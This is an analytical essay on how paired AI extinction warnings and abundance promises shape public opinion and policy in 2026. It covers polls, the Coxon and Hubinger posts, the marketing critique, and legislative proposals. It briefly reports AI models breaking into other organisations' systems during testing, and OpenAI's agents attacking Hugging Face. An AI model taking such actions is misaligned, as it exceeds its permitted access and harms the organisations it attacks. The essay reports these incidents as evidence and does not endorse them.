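| Reuters/Ipsos, US, 2026 | Worried about higher electricity rates | 77% |
| Gallup and Economist/YouGov, US, 2026 | Opposed to a data centre in their area | 71% or more |

Americans had been evenly split three ways on data centres, but a majority came to oppose them in February and March 2026. Opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year. AI researchers and executives had already been warning about extinction for years, but this had not stopped people from objecting to a nearby data centre or a higher electricity bill. Their opposition is evidence against a strong version of Lennard's argument, though it predates the much louder warnings of September.

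### The Coxon and Hubinger posts

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years working on the early stages of model training at Anthropic and OpenAI. In a series of social media posts, he accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". According to The Washington Times (2026), he wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before the decade ends.

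The posts drew far more views than earlier warnings had. Lichtenberg reported more than 100 million within days. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024, also over safety, drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million. Axios reported over 110 million views for Coxon's post in one article and 142 million for his warning on X in another. One person could account for several views, a difference Lichtenberg blurs when he writes of "over 100 million accounts".

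Coxon's warning gained authority when Hubinger, who was still leading a safety team at Anthropic, endorsed it and estimated the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Axios said his post made the warning "vastly more explosive". Hinton then told the BBC that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). US politicians from both parties reacted within about two days.

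Lichtenberg suggests that the argument had changed little and that anger about data centres had prepared the audience. He also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, then repeat it, so others hear it more often. This can happen with both true and false claims, so Coxon's warning is not more credible than Sharma's just because far more people saw it.

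Anger about data centres may have helped spread the fear of extinction, in which case the two concerns reinforced each other instead of competing. But all the polls above predate Coxon's post, so they cannot show whether people became more afraid of extinction afterwards or less concerned about jobs and electricity prices. Pollsters would need to ask similar samples the same questions before and after the posts. Even then, it would be hard to separate the effect of Coxon's warning from that of other AI news in the same weeks.

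### What listeners heard in "10%"

Axios argued that researchers and the public understood p(doom) estimates differently. Inside an AI laboratory, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but to most other people it sounds like a safety warning. Axios compared it to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe and that nobody knew how to make it safe.

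An estimate based on uncertainty can change more easily than one based on extensive testing. Suppose a researcher thinks the true risk could be 0%, 5% or 25%, and considers each equally likely. The average is 10%, but new evidence could quickly move the estimate to either end of that range. An engineer who had tested thousands of parts and found that a tenth of them failed would barely change the figure after one more test. Anyone who thinks Hubinger's number came from measurements like the engineer's has misunderstood it.

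But someone who hears a 10% estimate as an alarm may have understood it correctly. A passenger faces the same 10% chance of dying whether the figure comes from thorough testing or from an expert's ignorance, and an airline that knew so little about its aircraft should not be flying them. Hubinger also seems to have meant his post as a warning, since he wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and said that Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

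A bare percentage can suggest that the outcome is a matter of luck. Amodei raised this objection when he declined to give CNN a figure. A listener who believes the outcome is luck might see no point in supporting safety rules.

### Whether the warnings are marketing

Axios reported that many people dismissed Hubinger's post as either a blunder or a calculated use of fear. Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market flotation that could value it at $2 trillion. An earlier essay in Undark argued that "Doomsaying is great marketing" because persuading the public that AI could end human existence is an effective way for AI scientists to show that their work is important.

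Coxon anticipated the charge and wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." A denial proves little, since anyone running a stunt would deny it too. He also made a more informative claim, that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press and express more fear in private. If that is true, they are understating their fears in public, whereas a marketing campaign would exaggerate them. But outsiders cannot check what people say in private.

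The business case for frightening people is also doubtful. Swoboda and colleagues note that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products, and that a company risks stricter regulation by stirring up fear. Lennard herself mentions that AI shares fell during the September warnings. Axios described the labs as "in full panic" about public hostility even before Anthropic's researchers spoke out.

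A fund manager who hears that AI could overpower humanity might conclude that it will be extremely valuable, while a voter might want to ban it. Axios noted that critics see either hypocrisy or "fear-based marketing" when companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars on development. But a warning can be sincere and also help to sell shares, so proof that a company profited from one would not show that it invented the danger.

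The warnings could mislead the public if they exaggerated what AI can do. Bender made this accusation in 2023, when she said that the extinction statement made the technology look "way more powerful and effective than it is". The accusation became harder to sustain in July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing, as reported in ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Some observers pointed out that people had switched off some of the safeguards in these tests. The incidents are a long way from extinction, but they show that the systems have dangerous abilities.

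### Expectations of abundance

There is much less evidence on whether promises of abundance mislead people. Only 31% of respondents in the Seismic Foundation's survey were confident that AI would benefit humanity, so most people in those five countries did not accept even a modest version of the promise. Women and people on lower incomes were more worried than average about AI's negative effects. Axios suggests that people are sceptical because they judge the promises by their own experience. A manager who uses AI to search the web and improve emails may see little reason to believe it will soon transform everyone's life.

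Hoes and Gilardi's participants considered benefits from AI more likely than existential risks. But "benefits" covers much more than abundance, and someone can expect better cancer treatment without expecting money to stop mattering in 2036. One group read only positive headlines, so the experiments could in principle show whether good news raises expectations, but Hoes and Gilardi report only the effects of the existential-risk headlines.

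A minority who believed the promise could still lose a lot. If a 30-year-old heard Musk's forecast about 2036 and stopped putting $3,000 a year into a pension for ten years, the pension would be worth about $38,000 less at age 40 and about $128,000 less at 65, assuming a 5% annual return. If Musk were wrong, the saver would bear the whole cost. A population average could easily miss such people, so pollsters would have to ask about specific plans, such as saving or training for a job, as well as general optimism.

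The promise of abundance could also affect how people interpret hardship. An essay for the Social Science Research Council compares stories about AI to religious accounts of the end of the world, in which upheaval has to come before a new Eden. Altman's talk of "a painful adjustment" on the way to a richer world has a similar structure. Someone who accepts it might see ten years of unemployment as a passing stage and put less pressure on politicians to deal with it. This effect is plausible, but the comparison is based on the stories, not on how audiences responded to them.

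### Whether people can picture the middle

The claim that people lack a picture of the middle is the hardest of the three to test because it concerns what they can imagine. Some evidence comes from *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study whose participants said that popular culture had polarised views of AI. One expert from the arts and humanities said that the vivid stories in books about superintelligence make the subject easy to talk about, but that this does not mean the greatest risk lies there.

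In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals between 2021 and 2023. They found that people make sense of AI through familiar frames, such as whether to speed development up or slow it down. They suggest that nuanced positions are hard to promote when people rely on these frames. If AI will both improve medicine and concentrate wealth, for instance, it is not obvious whether to go faster or slower.

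The most detailed numbers come from the Lex Fridman podcast, where Hassabis and Pichai answered questions about p(doom). In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to extract speakers' conclusions and the reasons they gave. Two people checked the results for 30 speakers. The researchers then paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one on the same topic, leaving out pairs from a single speaker, and asked whether one person could hold both.

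| Topic | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Neutral | Optimistic–pessimistic pairs that contradict each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 87 | 106 | 16 (8%) | 82% |
| Jobs | 66 | 36 | 18 (15%) | 37% |
| Human relationships | 36 | 29 | 33 (34%) | 26% |

A guest might be neutral about existential risk because the evidence seems too weak to support either side, so a neutral conclusion does not imply that they expect a middling future. An optimistic conclusion may mean only that they expect humanity to survive, even if the future is mediocre or unequal.

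The final column is more useful. Most pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about jobs could both be true. For example, one speaker might expect AI to make workers more productive, and another might expect it to concentrate the profits in a few companies. Together they describe an unequal future, even if neither meant to. Most opposing conclusions about existential risk cannot be combined this way. Listeners can therefore piece together a picture of outcomes between the two extremes from public discussion of AI, but they are less likely to manage this from an argument about doom. The guests on one podcast don't represent everything people hear about AI, and counting what speakers say does not show what their listeners remember.

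Neither Hoes and Gilardi nor Trippenbach and colleagues tested statements that pair catastrophe with benefits. Hoes and Gilardi showed people one or the other, and Trippenbach and colleagues compared different kinds of risk. We can't work out the effect of the pair by adding the effects of its two halves, because the promise might calm the fear, each half might make the other more believable, or the contrast might make listeners forget the outcomes in between.

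Researchers could test this by adding two groups to Hoes and Gilardi's design. One would read a paired statement like Amodei's, and the other would read the same statement followed by a description of a mixed future. All participants would then divide 100% among the five outcomes that AI Impacts uses in its surveys of researchers, from extremely good to extremely bad. If the paired statement misleads people about the three middle outcomes, its readers should give them less probability than readers who saw no statement, and adding the description should restore at least some of that probability.

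## How the two extremes enter AI policy

A statement that pairs a risk of extinction with a promise of abundance could change policy without changing public opinion, because it only has to influence the relatively few people who write laws and budgets. If they think the main question is whether AI will kill everyone or make everyone rich, they may turn to the people who build the most advanced systems and see little reason to consult a labour economist. They may also focus on whether to test, slow or ban powerful AI to prevent extinction, or build it sooner to bring abundance. Tax, competition, labour and welfare policy could then look secondary, since unemployment benefits, for example, would seem to matter little if either outcome were near.

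Researchers could check each of these claims.

| Claimed effect | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI executives and catastrophe researchers become the recognised experts | Their share of witnesses and advisers rises after prominent warnings | Unions, economists and civil rights groups keep their places |
| Lawmakers favour measures against catastrophe or for speed | Bills borrow their definitions and arguments from the warnings or the promises | Lawmakers reject what the speakers ask for |
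| Tax, competition, labour and welfare policy looks secondary | Lawmakers drop such bills and give catastrophe or abundance as the reason | Such bills pass as often as before, or more often |

Timing alone is weak evidence that a speech influenced a law. A law that passes a month after a speech may have taken two years to write, or one event, such as a cyberattack, may have prompted both. Successive drafts of a bill and interviews with officials would be better evidence, but most critics of the two extremes rely on what people have written in public.

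### "The Stories We Govern By"

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares the "sociotechnical imaginaries" of three groups, meaning shared pictures of a future society that institutions adopt and act on. It analyses one manifesto-style text from each group.

| Group | Text | Future it describes | Implication for governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who fear extinction | *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Superintelligence with the wrong goals wipes out humanity | Build a global "off switch" for its development |
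| Accelerationists, who want faster development | *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the investor Marc Andreessen | Technology and markets bring growth without limit | Keep out of the way |
| Critical AI scholars | *Research Philosophy*, by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) | Technology serves marginalised communities, which can refuse it | Move power and money to the people affected |

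Oldenburg and Papyshev ask the same four sets of questions about each text: what the future society looks like, who wins and loses in it, whether AI continues earlier progress or breaks with it, and how much people can still change. They find that the three groups want very different things but argue in a similar way, each treating the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy. MIRI considers disaster almost certain without a halt, Andreessen sees no route to prosperity except free markets, and DAIR expects inequality to deepen without resistance from below.

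Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that stories of AI doom and abundance narrow the range of policies that governments consider workable. They would prefer governments to record the harms and benefits AI actually produces, try rules on a small scale and revise them, and make it easier for people harmed by AI to complain and get compensation.

Their evidence shows much more about the arguments in the three texts than about governments. They say it is unclear how these ideas reach policymakers, whether through lobbying, the media or some other channel, and leave that question to future interviews. Manifestos also tend to be more extreme than the views of people who share their general outlook. None of the three comes from the head of a leading AI company, and none is a paired statement like Amodei's.

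Some of their policy examples are also open to question. They criticise President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI for using computing power as a measure of danger, which in their view reduced governance to technical containment and pushed labour aside. But the order also had sections on supporting workers and on civil rights. They say Britain's AI Security Institute balances catastrophic risks with current harms, including bias. But when the British government gave the institute that name in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, so that it could concentrate on the most serious risks. That decision supports their thesis better than the executive order does, because the government explicitly set a lesser harm aside.

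The most serious objection to Oldenburg and Papyshev's alternative is that nobody can learn from a catastrophe that leaves no survivors. They reply that nuclear regulators plan for rare disasters and also revise their rules after real accidents, such as Three Mile Island and Fukushima. They admit the comparison might fail if the first major AI accident killed everyone, and they leave that question unresolved.

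### AlgorithmWatch and "the boring middle"

AlgorithmWatch, a European research and campaigning organisation, makes a related argument in a position paper by Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They take long-term risks seriously but see three weaknesses in debates that revolve around AGI:

- **Determinism.** People begin by assuming that AGI might arrive, then treat its arrival as a fact that every other policy must fit around. Whether to build it stops being a choice.
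- **False precision.** Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they object to personal guesses that look like measurements.
- **An illusion of neutrality.** Almost everybody opposes extinction, so preventing it looks uncontroversial. Decisions about rights or wages force politicians to choose between competing interests.

Loi and colleagues add that worrying about extinction is convenient for AI companies, because their profits are safe if AI remains controllable and no longer matter if it doesn't. Fixing a current harm, by contrast, may cost them money now.

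Part of this criticism applies only to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions. A longtermist can multiply a 1% risk by an almost endless number of future people and conclude that it outweighs any present harm. But Amodei's statement doesn't depend on that calculation, because a 25% chance of disaster is alarming even to someone who cares only about people alive now.

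Loi and colleagues' most specific example of influence concerns the US Senate. In 2022, a fellowship run by Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in the effective altruism movement, placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy through a series of "Insight Forums". Loi and colleagues call this a direct channel of influence. It shows access, but they identify no decision that Heinrich would have made differently without it. One of the nine forums dealt with "doomsday scenarios", and others dealt with the workforce, elections and privacy, so the agenda also included outcomes between the two extremes.

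The news site Quartz argues that extreme stories about AI are useful because they justify extreme responses, such as pouring money into AI laboratories or exempting them from oversight. By contrast, it writes, "The boring middle justifies nothing except careful, deliberate work." Quartz bases this middle view on Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI is a normal technology, and points out that decades of such work made food and aviation safe.

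The claim is too simple in both directions. A small chance of disaster can justify ordinary precautions, such as the bank stress tests and earthquake building codes that Quartz itself mentions. A middle outcome can also justify drastic action. If a fifth of workers permanently lost their jobs, a government might have to rebuild its entire tax and welfare system, even with no risk of extinction.

### From the Senate hearing to the White House accord

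The speeches, essays and proposals of 2023 to 2026 allow a rough test of these arguments. Amodei published three of them in 2026. *Policy on the AI Exponential* set out a broad programme in June, *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower development in September, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed principles for legislation in November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to outlaw superintelligence permanently. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026) reports the main terms of the White House accord.

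| Text or proposal | Extinction or catastrophe | Abundance | Jobs or distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman to the US Senate, May 2023 | AI could "go quite wrong" | AI may one day help cure cancer and tackle climate change | Some jobs will disappear, but better ones will follow |
| Vice President JD Vance in Paris, February 2025 | Rejects "hand-wringing about safety" | A new industrial revolution | AI will raise workers' productivity and wages |
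| Amodei, June 2026 | AI might come to threaten humanity itself | Very fast growth and many new medicines | Wage insurance, tax changes and possible long-term income support |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Loss of control, cyberattacks and bioterrorism | Cures for most major diseases in 5–10 years | "Serious economic disruption" is among the risks |
| Amodei, November 2026 | The right choices can make the risks "very small" | "Extraordinary benefits" | None of the five principles for legislation |
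| Sanders and Casar's bill | AI too powerful for humans to control | None in the reported terms | None in the reported terms |
| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | Internal controls and outside audits for makers of very powerful AI | None in the reported terms | None in the reported terms |

The hearing at which Altman testified supports the claim about who gets heard. Two of the three witnesses, Altman and Christina Montgomery of IBM, worked for AI companies, and the third was Gary Marcus, a prominent critic. Altman proposed safety standards, independent audits and an agency to license the most capable models. Congress did not create the agency. The hearing also counts against the idea that talk of extinction draws attention away from jobs. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's old warning that superhuman AI might threaten "the continued existence of humanity", then suggested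 that Altman may have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which Blumenthal called his own "biggest nightmare". Altman answered about employment. After Marcus pointed out that Altman hadn't named his worst fear, Altman said it was "significant harm to the world".

Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He presented higher wages as a result of AI's growth, which leaves little reason for a separate policy to support workers. He also warned that large companies might ask for safety rules to protect themselves from rivals. President Trump had signed an order on "removing barriers" to American leadership in AI on 23 January, almost three weeks earlier, so Vance was explaining a policy change the administration had already made.

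The desire for speed led to a direct threat to laws on outcomes between doom and abundance. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that differing state rules would slow the United States in its race with China. The ban would have covered many state laws on subjects such as deepfakes and automated hiring. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

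Amodei's June essay discusses distribution in more detail than any other source in the table. He fears an economy stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting". He proposes better statistics on job losses, tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, and wage insurance, which pays people the difference when they have to take a lower-paid job. If AI permanently reduces the demand for workers, he would add long-term income support, funded by taxes on AI companies or capital gains. Anthropic's proposals include a larger safety net and capital accounts, which would give people a share in investments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

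Amodei's proposals on safety were more developed than those on job losses. Anthropic published a legislative proposal for testing advanced models but only a "policy framework" for job losses. Amodei compared the testing to the work of the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft, and he wanted it to begin now. He would hold off on income support until there was evidence that job losses were large and permanent.

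**The call to slow down.** The three steps in Amodei's September plan were independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Companies would use the time gained by slowing down for work including alignment, testing and studying how models work internally, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*. His five principles in November were risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI's role in improving itself, and a controlled overall pace. He included economic policy among his main proposals in June, but not in September or November.

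Amodei gives two reasons for his change of mind. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and in July OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He had also already published his economic proposals and did not need to repeat them each time. This is a simpler explanation than fear of catastrophe displacing concern about jobs, although that would produce the same pattern.

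In November, Amodei repeated his objection to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice". *Anthropic* (2026), in the Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, reports that he still paired the risks with a future of abundance and medical wonders. This pairing led him to fairly moderate policy positions. He opposed a pause and suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build a better one. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait.

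Sanders and Casar's bill fits Quartz's argument best, since the permanent ban it proposes is an extreme response to an extreme danger. Casar dismissed Amodei's essay, saying "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." But Sanders has not treated jobs as secondary. In October 2025, his committee staff warned that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years, and he called for a 32-hour working week and a tax on companies that replace workers with machines.

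Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" 17 days after Amodei's September essay. The accord is voluntary and provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Amodei notes that its steps are similar to his embedded evaluators. The timing suggests that he had some influence, as does OpenAI's decision to match his commitment before the signing. But the attack on Hugging Face had already given every company a reason to accept outside checks. The companies were also agreeing to rules for themselves, so the accord may only record what they were willing to do.

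### Being heard and getting laws passed

According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman, Musk and Hassabis all backed Amodei's September proposal, and both the American president and a Chinese state newspaper responded to it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to giving one executive this role in AI policy. He agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

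The proposal drew attention but not agreement. Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that American AI legislation was still largely stalled at the end of November. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's ideas outside Anthropic.

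The Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and take control in January 2027. Stanton expects this could revive legislation, although the White House may resist it. The Democrats' choice of bills will be a better test of the three claims than the stalemate of 2026, when Congress passed little on either catastrophe or jobs.

### Laws on harms short of catastrophe

Lawmakers passed several laws on outcomes between extinction and abundance while AI leaders were talking about those two extremes. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets strict rules for AI used in hiring, lending and education, and separate duties for developers of the most powerful models. In May 2025 the United States made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones.

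California is a closer comparison because one state acted on both kinds of harm. In September 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that requires leading AI developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes. Two weeks later he vetoed a bill to restrict how employers use AI to discipline and fire workers. He objected that the workplace bill was too broad, not that extinction mattered more, and he signed safety rules for companion chatbots in the same month as the veto, so his decisions don't clearly fit the pattern critics describe.

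In September 2026 California banned employers from leaving the decision to fire someone to AI alone. The same month, Coxon's resignation from Anthropic made the risk of extinction front-page news. The warnings about extinction clearly did not prevent the ban, and they probably did not cause it, because the legislature had been considering workplace AI since the previous year.

All these laws restrict particular uses of AI. None of them distributes the profits from AI or replaces lost wages, so they are weaker evidence against the claim about tax and welfare policy. But talk of extremes is only one possible cause of delay in those areas. New taxes are unpopular with the people who would pay them, and legislators may be waiting for the large job losses to happen.

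### Whether protection against catastrophe helps with lesser harms

Measures against catastrophe could also make a troubled future less likely. An independent tester who finds that a model can break into computer networks may prevent an attack on a power grid, as well as thousands of smaller attacks on shops and town governments. Outside evaluators could catch a company hiding safety incidents of any size. Slower development would give workers and legislators more time to adapt. Delaying each of four generations of models by 90 days would give them almost an extra year.

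How far the benefits extend depends on what auditors may examine and what happens when they find a problem. Under Amodei's June proposal, the government could block a model only because of risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that worsens those risks. If a tester found that the model unfairly rejected older job applicants, the government could not use this power to stop its release. Amodei wants narrow limits partly to prevent officials from punishing companies for political reasons. That concern is reasonable, but discrimination and job losses would then need separate laws.

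Safety rules can also worsen some outcomes between the two extremes. A large company can afford expensive tests more easily than a new rival can, so requiring them could concentrate the industry further, as Vance feared. Amodei's proposal reduces this problem by applying only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power.

A federal safety law could do more damage if it cancelled state laws on other subjects. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that Congress override state rules only on the safety functions that an equally strong federal law covers. States could still regulate matters such as child safety and consumer protection. For example, Congress could require tests of AI models for biological weapons risks without affecting California's ban on letting AI fire workers.
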